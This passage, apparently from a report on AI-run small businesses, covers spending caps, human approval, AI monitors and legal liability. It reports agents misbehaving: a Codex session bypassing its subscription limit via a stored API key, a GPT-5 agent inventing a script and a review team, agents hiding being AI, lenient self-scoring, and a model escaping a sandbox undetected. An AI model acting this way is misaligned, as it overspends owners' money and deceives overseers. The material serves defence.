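Suppose the business has a spending cap of $100 and has spent $95. The lead agent starts 20 sub-agents at once, and each tries to spend $5 testing an advertisement. Each one checks whether $95 plus $5 is within the cap, and every check passes because none of the others has spent anything yet. All 20 then spend their $5, and the total reaches $195.

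If n sub-agents check the remaining budget at the same moment and each then spends an amount a, they can exceed the cap by up to (n − 1) × a. With 20 sub-agents spending $5 each, that is 19 × $5 = $95. The possible overspend grows with the number of sub-agents, and a test with one agent will never reveal it.

Khan reproduced the error with real model calls. In each of 30 trials, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each sub-agent used 23, for a total of 69. He then added a lock so that only one sub-agent at a time could check the budget and reserve money from it, and the overshoot disappeared in all 30 trials.

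To prevent this, the software should check the budget and deduct the money in one step. The first sub-agent to request money reserves $5, the ledger then shows $100 as taken, and the software refuses the other 19 requests. If the advertisement costs only $3, the software returns $2 to the budget. Unlike the lock on a scheduled job, which should expire after a crash, the reservation should stay in place until somebody has checked with the supplier whether the payment went through.

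Sub-agents can also multiply the inference cost. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, gives each sub-agent the parent's full history by default. With a history of 800,000 tokens, 20 sub-agents would together read 16 million tokens before doing any work. The post suggests a maximum of two sub-agents at a time, which the software enforces, and a rule about passing on less history, which is only advice to the model.

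### Limits that nothing enforces

A limit in a settings page can also fail to stop an agent from spending. In July 2026, a developer split a large batch of images and videos among ten Codex sessions on a flat-rate subscription. According to the developer's account, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, one session used up its allowance and then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service, using a key stored in its working folder. The scripts made 1,917 requests and cost about $453 in one day.

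The pay-per-use account was prepaid, which should have limited the damage, but it was set to refill automatically and charged the developer's card three times, for a total of $329.25. The developer had also set a monthly limit of $600, but the July bill came to $812.47. At least in this case, OpenAI's limit had "behaved as notifications rather than circuit breakers".

The instructions forbade the ChatGPT website but did not mention the pay-per-use service, because the developer had never planned to use it. Separate scripts made the paid calls, so they did not appear in Codex's own request log. An owner therefore has to check the provider's bill for spending and keep keys and cards that the agent doesn't need out of its reach.

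A spending limit that the provider enforces can still fail if it takes effect too late. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, and told it to scan a hobbyists' network called DN42. The agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeated the whole set-up several times. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30, a bill it later reduced to $1,894. People familiar with the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

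AWS lets customers set budgets that trigger an action, but the billing data behind them can be up to 24 hours old. AWS's activity log records a server rental within minutes. A rule that refuses large servers acts even sooner, because it blocks the rental itself. InfoQ recommends such rules and a separate account for each agent. These measures also help against thieves. In another case in the same article, attackers stole an agency's access keys and ran up $14,000 in a day on an account that normally cost $10 to $15 a month.

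### What a proved limit covers

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) checked their own software and found six limits that it declared but no code enforced. One of their proofs depended on one of these limits.

Their harness is meant to let an owner calculate the most work a job can involve before starting it. Each step has a worker, a separate check that the worker cannot edit, and a fixed limit on attempts. The step ends when the check passes or the attempts run out. It must end because each attempt raises the count by one and nothing in the step lowers it.

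Repairs make the proof harder. If a later step fails, it can send the work back to an earlier one, and every step from there on gets its attempts back. If each step had its own allowance of repairs, two steps could restart each other forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore give the whole job a single allowance of R repairs, which never refills. The maximum number of attempts is then

(R + 1) × (the sum of the attempts allowed for each step)

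Suppose a stock order has three steps: choosing a supplier, drafting the order and sending it. Each step gets five attempts, and the agent is allowed two repairs, each with a new set of attempts. The maximum is 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. If each attempt costs at most 20 cents, the attempts can cost no more than $9 in total, and the owner knows that limit before the agent starts.

The harness also enforces its ceiling during an attempt, and reserves part of it for the worker to write a handover. With a 60-minute ceiling and a five-minute reserve, work stops after 55 minutes and the worker finishes the handover by 60.

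The bound leaves out the check's running time. The harness never cuts a check short, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. If the last check takes two minutes, a job with a 60-minute limit ends after 62 minutes. The gap is minor when the check is a small program, as it is throughout the catalogue that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. An owner who uses a paid model as the checker would have to cap the checker separately. The proof also assumes that every run of the worker and the check ends, and it doesn't count time spent waiting for a person's approval.

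For a shop, the larger gap is that the bound covers only one job. A heartbeat that starts such a job every half hour could spend 48 × $9 = $432 a day, or about $158,000 a year, without breaking any limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that each job ends, but their proof doesn't limit how many jobs a business starts, so the owner has to add that limit.

In one of their tests, they changed the harness to keep the count of repairs in memory instead of reading it from the ledger. The job never ended because the count reset to zero with every restart. A daily spending total kept only in the agent's memory would also reset, so an agent that crashes ten times in a day could spend up to eleven times its daily budget.

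### Choosing the caps

An owner needs caps over several periods, since each lets some kinds of loss through. The amounts below are examples for a small shop.

| Cap | Amount | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $100 | A $500 payment to a fraudster | Ten payments of $50 |
| Per day | $200 | The fifth of those payments | $150 wasted every day |
| For the life of the business | $10,000 of losses | That waste, after 67 days | Any loss below $10,000 |

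The lifetime cap should apply to losses, because a profitable shop will eventually spend far more than $10,000 on stock. The simplest way to enforce it is a separate bank account that starts with $10,000, receives the shop's sales revenue, and has no overdraft or automatic refill. Staff wages and the outside alarm's subscription should come from another account.

A cap on inference cost is stronger at the provider than in the harness, because no script the agent writes can get around the provider's cap. After the $812 month, though, an owner has reason to test it. The owner can create a key with a $1 limit, make calls until the total passes $1, and see whether the provider blocks further calls.

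Commitments need a different method because their cost comes later. One way is to count the full term's cost against the cap per action. A service at $100 a month with a three-year contract then counts as $3,600, and the agent has to ask the owner. If the owner can cancel at any time, the service counts as $100, but the software should also add it to a list of recurring payments with its own cap. A $300 monthly cap on that list would have protected the shop whose subscriptions kept piling up.

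Limits on the agent's spending should also cover its promises to customers. The vending agent that sold $50,000 of credit for $1,000 paid out nothing in the sale, so a cap on payments would have allowed it. The software that issues credit has to block such sales.

Approval works only if the agent cannot commit the business without it. An agent with an email account can agree to a contract in one sentence. The owner can tell regular suppliers in writing that orders above a certain amount need a person's confirmation, but this doesn't cover suppliers the agent finds itself. For those, the remaining protection is software that holds outgoing emails that appear to accept an offer, and it will miss some.

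### When the agent reaches the cap

If the harness cuts the agent off in the middle of an order, the agent has to work out what happened in its next session. It is better to reserve part of the budget, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do. With a daily inference cap of $20, the agent could work until it has spent $18, then use the last $2 to list unfinished orders and unanswered customers. Ordinary software can then text the owner and tell customers that replies will take longer than usual.

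A cap that resets at midnight can hide a recurring problem. An agent that falls into the same loop every day will spend its full $20 each time, or $7,300 a year, while staying within its daily budget. The cap could reset by itself after the first stop, but a second stop within a week should keep the agent off until a person has found the cause.

The agent also needs to know that the cap is final. Codex's expensive workaround began when a session reached a limit and didn't stop. The developer now tells every session to record its progress and stop when it reaches a limit, and not to use any paid service. This is sensible, but compaction can drop the instruction, so removing the agent's keys to paid services is more reliable.

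### What a tight cap costs

A cap may block work that was worth doing. Khan tested his budget software on 40 small tasks with a five-cent cap. The software completed 22 and refused 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents, because it reserved an average of 5.64 times what a call actually cost. Better estimates reduce this over-reserving, but the most accurate method Khan tested added about one to two seconds to every call.

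Dividing a small budget among sub-agents makes this worse. When Khan split the 60 units equally, each of the three sub-agents got 20 but needed to reserve 31, so none of them did anything. With the same 60 units in a shared pool with a lock, one sub-agent finished its work. With 100 units split three ways, all three finished. Separate budgets are simple and safe when there is money to spare, but otherwise a shared pool is better.

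For inference cost, a generous cap is usually cheaper than a tight one. Suppose a shop's agent costs $4 to run on a normal day and $12 on each of the ten busiest days of the year. With a $10 cap, the agent would shut off before closing time on those ten days. If each early stop loses $100 of profit, the cap costs the shop $1,000 a year. A $20 cap avoids this loss. If the agent's spending runs out of control 3.65 times a year, the higher cap allows at most another $10 of waste each time, or $36.50 a year. The owner could still set a warning at $10 to catch unusual days.

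Purchases call for different reasoning. Raising the daily purchase limit from $200 to $2,000 lets the agent accept a good bulk offer, but it also lets a fraudster take ten times as much in one day. An owner can keep the limit low and personally approve the occasional large order.

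## Supervising the agent

An owner who approves the occasional large order is supervising the agent. A person can also review the agent's work afterwards. An AI manager can set the agent's targets and rule on its requests, and an AI monitor can read its logs and raise an alert when something looks wrong.

| Supervisor | Sees | Reacts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who approves | The proposed action and the agent's reason for it | Before the action, once the person is available | The person's time, and the wait |
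| Person who reviews | Records of what the agent did | Hours or days later | The person's time |
| AI manager | What the agent reports and asks for | Within minutes | A second model bill |
| AI monitor | Messages and actions, sometimes the agent's reasoning | Within seconds to half an hour | Part of a second model bill, and false alarms |

A person who reviews the agent's actions afterwards can stop a failure that is still going on, but cannot recover $500 that the agent has already sent to a fraudster. Requiring approval beforehand can prevent that payment, and so can a monitor, if the software holds each action until the monitor has cleared it.

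### The review load for one agent

Suppose a shop's agent takes 400 steps a day. Most are lookups and notes, but 50, such as emails, orders and price changes, affect people outside the shop. Five of those 50 commit a large sum of money or are hard to undo. The supervisor's time costs $30 an hour.

| What the person reads | Minutes a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 steps, at 30 seconds each | 200 | $36,500 |
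| The 50 outside actions, at two minutes each | 100 | $18,250 |
| The five serious actions, at three minutes each, and ten of the other 45, at one minute each | 25 | about $4,560 |

Approving all 50 outside actions costs $50 a day, well under half of the roughly $133 that Luna's model costs. For a single agent, the delay is therefore a bigger obstacle than the wages. If the 50 actions are spread evenly around the clock and the owner sleeps for eight hours, about 17 arrive at night and wait four hours on average. The reviewing workload also depends on the model, since a cautious one sends more requests. GPT-6.2 Astra requested human help 21 times in Andon Labs' 77-hour test.

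Keeping the owner attentive is harder than finding time for the reviews. If the agent asks for approval of 50 outside actions a day, and one action every 100 days is seriously wrong, the owner approves about 5,000 harmless requests for every bad one. If the agent asks only about the five serious actions each day, and the bad one is among them, the ratio falls to about 500.

The daily sample of ten has a 22% chance of including any particular mistake among the other 45 actions. A mistake that the agent makes every day has only a 17% chance of escaping the sample for a whole week. Sampling therefore suits repeated mistakes, such as needless discounts, while any action that could do serious damage the first time belongs on the approval list.

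### A person at the purchasing step

Human approval has caught mistakes by the agents that run Andon Labs' vending machines. In 2025 the software that connected the agents to Slack gave them only each user's name. Somebody made a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs reports that no order went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase. In another case, a customer who claimed to have $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to MIT about licensing them, but human review stopped it.

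Anyone would refuse these two requests, since a vending machine business needs neither cheap laptops nor university algorithms. Ordinary losses are harder to see at the approval step. An order for 40 cans at a fair price looks fine to someone who doesn't know that the agent has promised to sell them at half that price, so the approval screen should show the promised selling price next to the cost.

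The MacBook trick was also an attack on supervision, because the agent could not tell who its supervisor was. Staff at Anthropic's shop caused a similar problem without a fake profile. During a vote on a name for the shop's new AI chief executive, they convinced the agent Claudius that an employee called Mihir had won the job, and the people running the project had to take back control. Software can identify the owner by an account number, which a copied profile doesn't share, and accept new rules only through the protected file that holds the goal.

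An approver can also fail by trusting the agent's account of what it is doing. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026), which summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, reports that agents attach their own explanations to the code they hand over, and that reviewers tend to accept the stated intention.

In Andon Labs' business, agents sometimes made up their explanations. An agent running on GPT-5 told an employee that it had a script that filled an Amazon basket and then paused for a person to click "Place Your Order". It had no such script. When the employee pressed it, it gave the script a name and listed its inputs. When threatened with shutdown, it offered to stop using the script but never admitted inventing it. Another agent, asked who made sure its prices were fair, invented a team of four and a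 rule that at least two of them reviewed every price change. An owner who asks an agent how it is supervised may get a description of supervision that doesn't exist. The approver needs to see the actual order page or supplier's email.

### When nobody answers

Requiring human approval makes the business depend on someone being available. In one Andon Labs deployment, a chief-executive agent oversaw two other agents, and Andon Labs' staff paid refunds by hand. At one point, customers were asking for refunds and the staff did not respond. After about half an hour, the chief executive's reasoning had turned into lines of capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the annihilation of its "empire". It also wrote many notes and tasks in the same style, nearly all useless.

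Andon Labs found that this kind of language builds up as models read their own messages and each other's, and that in extreme cases the agents stop using their tools efficiently. It never saw an agent act on the threats. The more likely harm was to the business, because its customers were still waiting and its records now contained many false emergencies that later sessions would read.

A request for approval needs a deadline and a default answer. For example, software could pay a refund of less than $20 if nobody objects within 24 hours, with a limit of one per customer so that people don't learn to exploit the rule. A request to buy something would expire without approval. After two hours without an answer, the software could text a second person. It could also send the customer a standard message and keep the agent paused until the request is answered, so that the agent doesn't spend the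 wait repeatedly processing its own messages about the delay.

*90 Autonomous Runs* (Kreloff) describes a much longer absence. It is a self-report by an AI agent called Fermi, written during its 90th run. Fermi leads a group of eight agents that wake on a schedule. Their human operator set the group up, ran it for some months and then disappeared for two months. Fermi asked for help 14 times, got no answer and stopped asking. The operator came back at run 88, apologised and supplied the publishing account, newsletter access and means of payment that Fermi had lacked all along. Fermi published its first article in the same run, but its revenue after 90 runs was still zero.

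Nobody independent has confirmed this account, and it contradicts itself in places. For example, it includes a score for all 90 runs but also a statement that five runs left no score. The detail about asking is still useful, because an agent that has given up asking looks, from outside, like one that needs nothing. Software can keep each unanswered request open in the ledger and show the owner how many there are and how old the oldest is.

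### How people's attention wears down

A supervisor who is present can also stop looking closely. The clearest figures come from computer security, where analysts handle thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that 71% of these analysts experience burnout. One shop will never produce that many alerts, so its owner is more likely to start pressing "approve" out of habit than to burn out.

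People may pay less attention to an agent as they get used to it. At Anthropic's shop, staff spent many months trying to trick the agent, Claudius, which amounted to free testing of the whole set-up. When the attempts slowed down, Anthropic suspected that the novelty was wearing off and handed the agent to reporters at The Wall Street Journal so that new people would try to trick it.

A quiet month may mean only that customers made fewer attempts to trick the agent. Suppose customers try 100 times a month to get something for nothing, and 2% of attempts succeed. The owner sees two incidents a month. If the customers get bored and try only 20 times a month, the owner sees one incident every two or three months. The agent appears five times as reliable, although it is as easy to fool as before.

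Supervision rules also erode. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe how exceptions to permissions pile up and staff remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything. Each removal looks sensible, but a rule that guards against something that happens once in three years on average has a 72% chance of flagging nothing in a given year. The researchers applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company pieced together from public documents, so their analysis identifies ways supervision could fail but doesn't measure how often it has.

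An owner can measure how often they wrongly approve requests by planting bad ones. Once a week, software adds a request to the approval queue that nobody should accept, such as an order at three times the usual price, and blocks it whatever the owner answers. If the owner approves three out of ten, the approval step is weak, although ten tests are too few to tell whether it misses 10% of bad requests or 60%. The same requests can test an AI manager that handles approvals.

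### An AI chief executive

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic put an AI manager named Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius, partly to apply pressure and partly to stop the discounts and free items of the first phase. Seymour had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. Claudius had to report in a Slack channel for the two agents and needed Seymour's approval for financial decisions.

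The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Giving fewer discounts but more refunds could easily lose money. Suppose everything in the shop sells for $10, and in a month the agent gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten full refunds. The shop forgoes $200 in discounts and $100 in refunds, or $300 in total. With 80% fewer discounts and three times the refunds, it forgoes $40 and $300, or $340 in total. Anthropic gave no dollar amounts, so the actual net effect is unknown, but it thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, Seymour. It also did not run the same months without Seymour for comparison.

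The agents also kept messaging each other when there was nothing to supervise. The staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Seymour and Claudius had been writing all night, using phrases such as "eternal transcendence". In one message Seymour celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which revenue had supposedly gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Each message prompted the other agent to reply, and the owner of a real shop would have paid for both sides of the conversation. Stricter instructions eventually stopped this.

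Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thought explained many of their shared blind spots. For example, neither agent saw a problem when a customer proposed the illegal onion contract. If an agent lets through 20 of 100 unreasonable requests, a manager that also misses one in five, but whose mistakes are independent of the agent's, would let through four of those 20. A manager that makes the same mistakes as the agent would let through all 20, and the owner would have paid for a second agent that caught nothing.

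Separate instructions made some difference, since Seymour refused about one request in nine. But both agents were eager to please, which Anthropic suspected came from their training. Seymour also relied on whatever Claudius passed on, and Claudius usually favored granting requests.

Fermi's group of agents had similar trouble. Kreloff reports that most of the eight agents "rubber-stamp", and that Fermi never scored its own runs below 3 out of 5. It postponed its most urgent goal, earning money, for 23 runs in a row while giving itself 4 out of 5. A simple comparison finally caught this. Every three runs, the system compared the stated priorities with the work done, and if an urgent goal had made no progress, the agent had to work on it, downgrade it or justify the gap.

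A separate critic agent with read-only access to everything also helped, and the account calls it the most valuable addition to the system. However, the scores did not vary much until after 47 runs and three rewrites of the scoring.

### Why checklists did more than the boss

Anthropic judged that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes it made. If a customer had asked for 50 printed mugs in the first phase, Claudius might have offered them at $8 each by Friday. Under the new procedure, it first had to look up the cost and the delivery time. If it found that the mugs cost $11 each and took three weeks, it would quote $15 and a date next month. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the shop could deliver at the prices and dates it quoted.

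Asking a manager whether $8 is reasonable produces another opinion from the same kind of model. Checking the supplier's cost before quoting adds a fact that neither model had, and it works no matter how inclined the agent is to please the customer. It adds only one or two steps per quote. An owner can make the procedure stricter by having the quoting tool block a price until the agent has entered the supplier's cost and a link to its source.

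Procedures cover only what somebody foresaw, and nobody would have put the onion law on a shop's checklist. But a general rule would have covered that contract, for example one requiring a person to approve any type of contract the shop has not made before.

Anthropic had more success with another kind of second agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other branded goods while Claudius sold food and drink. Anthropic credited the clear separation of roles. A small shop that can afford two agents is probably better off dividing the work between them than having one manage the other.

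### Monitors that read the logs

An AI monitor looks for signs of trouble and has no say in running the business. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines with more than 500 users, few enough for its staff to read almost every customer conversation. They could not also read the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other, so they gave that work to other models.

The monitors that check the logs as they come in read only short, overlapping windows of messages, which saves money. With 20-message windows that start every ten messages, the monitors read every message about twice, and any exchange of up to 11 messages falls entirely within one window. But a promise in message 5 and its breach in message 200 never appear in the same window. Andon Labs acknowledges that these monitors often cannot tell whether an agent is telling the truth.

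The company's occasional reviews of much longer stretches can reveal changes over weeks, but with monthly reviews, the company finds a problem an average of 15 days after it starts. A claim that is false from beginning to end may pass both checks. To catch the imaginary Amazon script, a monitor would need a list of the agent's real tools.

Andon Labs also gives its agents a place for private notes and tells them that nobody else can see it, but the staff and the monitors read it. This works only while the agents believe the notes are private, and the company has described the practice in a public report that later models may have been trained on.

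Narrow monitors may be better at spotting something odd. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes engineers at Anthropic who assign one Claude agent to the health of each component of a software system. They call these agents "superfans" and keep ordinary alerts running alongside them. The engineers say the superfans find subtle problems that the alerts miss, but they give no figures. In a shop, one monitor could follow only refunds and another only purchases.

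### What monitoring costs, in money and false alarms

Most monitors are slower than the agents they watch. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic but reviews it about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week. Monitors fall further behind when a new model is introduced, because their rules are based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them.

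Checking in real time costs more. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a finding by Anthropic that classifiers, small models that check each output against a policy, can add over 20% to inference cost. Luna's model costs about $4,000 a month, so a 20% increase would add about $800. A monitor that must judge whether an order makes sense would probably cost more than one that looks for forbidden content.

False alarms also take up the owner's time. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of the shop agent's 400 daily steps, the owner gets eight false alarms a day. At five minutes each, they take 40 minutes a day, compared with 25 minutes for approving and sampling by hand. If there is one real failure every 100 days, the owner gets 800 false alarms for each real failure.

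Layered checks reduce the number of false alarms. Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour in AI models, sells a monitor called Watcher that sits between a coding agent and its next action. As Inc. Russia describes it, a fast general filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a person. If the second check clears nine out of ten false alarms, the owner is left with fewer than one a day. But if it also wrongly clears one in ten of the real failures passed to it, and the first filter catches 80% of failures, the two together catch only 72%.

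### Agents that are harder to watch

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). One advanced model now commonly monitors another, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. In the paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

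In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

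This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off and orders to escape, which a shop's agent would not have. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. This suggests that strict permissions can make forbidden actions easier to detect as well as block them. When an agent has few tools and narrow access, doing something forbidden takes more steps, which gives the monitor more chances to catch it.

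Reading the agent's reasoning as well ought to help, but models now write less of it down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A shop's routine decisions are far easier than that, so a capable model may make most of them without writing down its reasons.

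Written reasoning can mislead the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian report, describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra read the logs of GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the difference or state how many logs the test covered. Persuasive explanations may have misled the monitor much as they mislead human reviewers. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, the problem that Seymour and Claudius had on a smaller scale.

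Other tests have found that reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch problems that the actions alone do not reveal. Agents in simulated businesses have written down plans to deceive, including Grok 4.7's policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and any monitor that read those notes could have flagged them. An owner can test whether the reasoning helps by planting known faults in old logs and running the monitor with and without it. It also makes sense to choose a monitor from a different developer than the agent's.

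Inc. Russia reports that the programmer Simon Willison also distrusts AI monitors because a model may try to deceive a monitor it suspects is watching. He prefers detailed logs of network traffic and conventional analysis tools. The equivalents for a shop are the bank statement, the till and the suppliers' invoices.

### Andonos, the manager inside Pion

Pion, the platform that Andon Labs opened to outside operators, puts an AI manager called Andonos between the owner and the working agents. iXBT's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian report on the launch, describes Andonos as a separate agent that assigns tasks to other models, follows their progress and keeps the business to its direction. The owner can step in at any level but only has to set a general direction, and receives updates through Andonos without dealing with the other agents.

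This saves the owner a lot of reading, but it also makes one model the source of nearly everything the owner knows about the business. If a working agent reports 90% of its problems to Andonos, and Andonos passes on 90% of those, the owner never hears about 19% of the problems, even if no agent intends to hide anything.

In its launch announcement, as translated in *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Andon Labs acknowledges the risks of autonomous businesses that nobody controls and calls automated monitoring its top priority. It says some mistakes, such as the vending agent's appeal to the FBI, will disappear as models get smarter, while other behaviour, such as collusion, will get worse. AISI's results are least encouraging for behaviour like collusion, because a model clever enough to collude well is also likely to be harder to catch.

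The company's position on human supervision is less settled. It writes in its Y Combinator profile that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." But in its 2025 safety report, it plans to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until the models and controls are robust enough, and its founders promised to monitor every interaction at Andon Market. The slogan fairly describes an owner who approves 5,000 requests between mistakes, but it fits the MacBook case badly, because the control that worked there was a person at the purchasing step.

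Pion's businesses were still losing money at its launch, according to iXBT. An outside owner joining should ask whether anyone at Andon Labs receives the monitors' alerts at night, and how quickly that person can stop a payment. Whatever the answers, the owner can keep the right to approve the few serious actions each day. The owner can also read the bank statement and a sample of the original emails every week without going through Andonos.

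## Answering for the business and shutting it down

An AI agent owns nothing and can't be sued, so when its supervisor misses a mistake, someone else has to pay for it. Under US law, the people and companies behind the agent are generally liable, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

### When the agent signs, hires or causes harm

Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An owner therefore can't get out of an order for 6,000 napkins by showing that nobody read it. The owner has a stronger case if the supplier knew the agent was exceeding its limits, which is another reason to tell suppliers about those limits in writing.

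A business may also have to answer for what its agent promises customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to a shop agent that promises a refund. The customer who bought a Cybertruck for $1 would have a weaker case, because courts generally don't enforce a bargain that the buyer must have known was a mistake.

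Andon Labs is the legal employer at Andon Market, so it would have to answer for any unlawful question that Luna asked in an interview. Observer reported that Luna did not always tell applicants on the phone that it was an AI, and that it told an Andon Labs employee that doing so would "likely deter good applicants". At the café in Stockholm, Mona applied for an alcohol licence in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give priority to a human. If a licensing office objects to a false application, it will take that up with the company. Strangers who object to the invoices they received from Bottleneck Labs' agents will likewise take that up with Bottleneck Labs.

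Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law mainly as a response to chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm, but the law's wording also covers an AI-run shop.

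The California law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, leaves other defences intact. Suppose an agent orders candles from a supplier that never tested them, and one sets fire to a customer's curtains. The owner can't use the agent's independent choice of supplier as a defence, but can still argue that the candle did not cause the fire, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the supplier was mostly to blame. The customer still has to prove her case, since the law removes a defence without creating a new kind of liability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on this defence "narrow but targeted".

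The law covers developers and modifiers as well as users, so the customer could also sue the company that made the model or the platform that ran the agent. Each defendant can then present evidence that another was at fault. The agent's logs are likely to matter. If they show that the agent had already ordered untested goods three times, the owner will struggle to argue that the fourth order was unforeseeable.

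All of this assumes that the customer can find somebody to sue. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports the complaint that agents are already trading and that no clear party is accountable when things go wrong. This seems too strong as a statement of US law, but it fairly describes what a buyer faces when an anonymous online shop takes the money and disappears.

### Can an AI own or direct a company?

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American company law had accidentally allowed something close to this. A person forms a limited liability company as its only member, or owner, signs an operating agreement committing the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and then leaves the company. The company can still own property and sign contracts, and the agreement still ties it to the program. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern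 read this as a default that the agreement could override. His *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021) returned to legal entities controlled only or mainly by agreement.

Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepted in a 2018 reply that such companies were possible, but warned that they would do best in crime, where having no human controller is the greatest advantage. He also expected regulation to fail, because a company can move its registration to the most lenient state or country. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that current law gave AI no such route to legal personhood.

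Lawmakers in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny AI legal status since 2022, and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

These laws change little for a shop, since AI systems already had no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from granting any. They do not settle whether an AI may run a company that is itself a legal person. A bill in Ohio would settle this by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, according to the text published by the Ohio Legislature.

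Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed algorithms to manage companies, under a law written for groups that run their affairs through programs on a blockchain. Members still own the company, and the law dissolves any such company that takes no action for a year.

Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering going further. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed "AIC", a company whose daily business an AI agent manages. It could own property, take on debts, and sue or be sued. It would have to keep a log of its activities. Its single member, a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded. Creditors could pursue the member for the AIC's debts only if the member had failed to fund it or had used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The AIC would start in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial, and a bill is likely to reach legislators in 2027.

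The standard for adequate funding matters more to the public than who manages the company. Suppose an AIC holds $10,000 and has a 1% chance each year of causing $500,000 of harm. Its funds are twice the average harm of $5,000 a year, but if the harm occurs, the victims get $10,000 and lose the other $490,000. Compulsory insurance would cover them for somewhat more than $5,000 a year, and the insurer would have a reason to ask who monitors the agent overnight.

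Argentina's government sent Congress a more radical bill in May 2026. It would replace the 1972 company law and let AI agents run a company with no shareholders. But The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) found that even the most autonomous type of company would need a human representative for acts that require a signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply.

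The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable person creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei replied that a legal category for AI-run firms would make them easier to regulate by giving regulators a named entity to deal with. The two claims are compatible. A register of AI-run firms would help a regulator find them, but a fine would achieve little if the firm had no money and nobody else was liable for it.

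The government conceded this point in August. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the new wording will require a responsible person, but that this can be a human or a legal entity, so another company could fill the role. At the end of September, the bill was still in committee. Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* notes that the academic proposal behind it included insurance, a human committee with joint liability and an off switch, none of which the bill spells out.

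For now, an owner in the United States or Europe who starts an AI-run business should expect to answer for it personally or through an ordinary company.

### European rules for an AI boss

The EU's AI Act treats many systems that select job applicants, assign work, monitor staff or decide on dismissals as "high-risk". An employer who uses one must assign a competent person to oversee it, tell the workers beforehand and keep its logs for at least six months.

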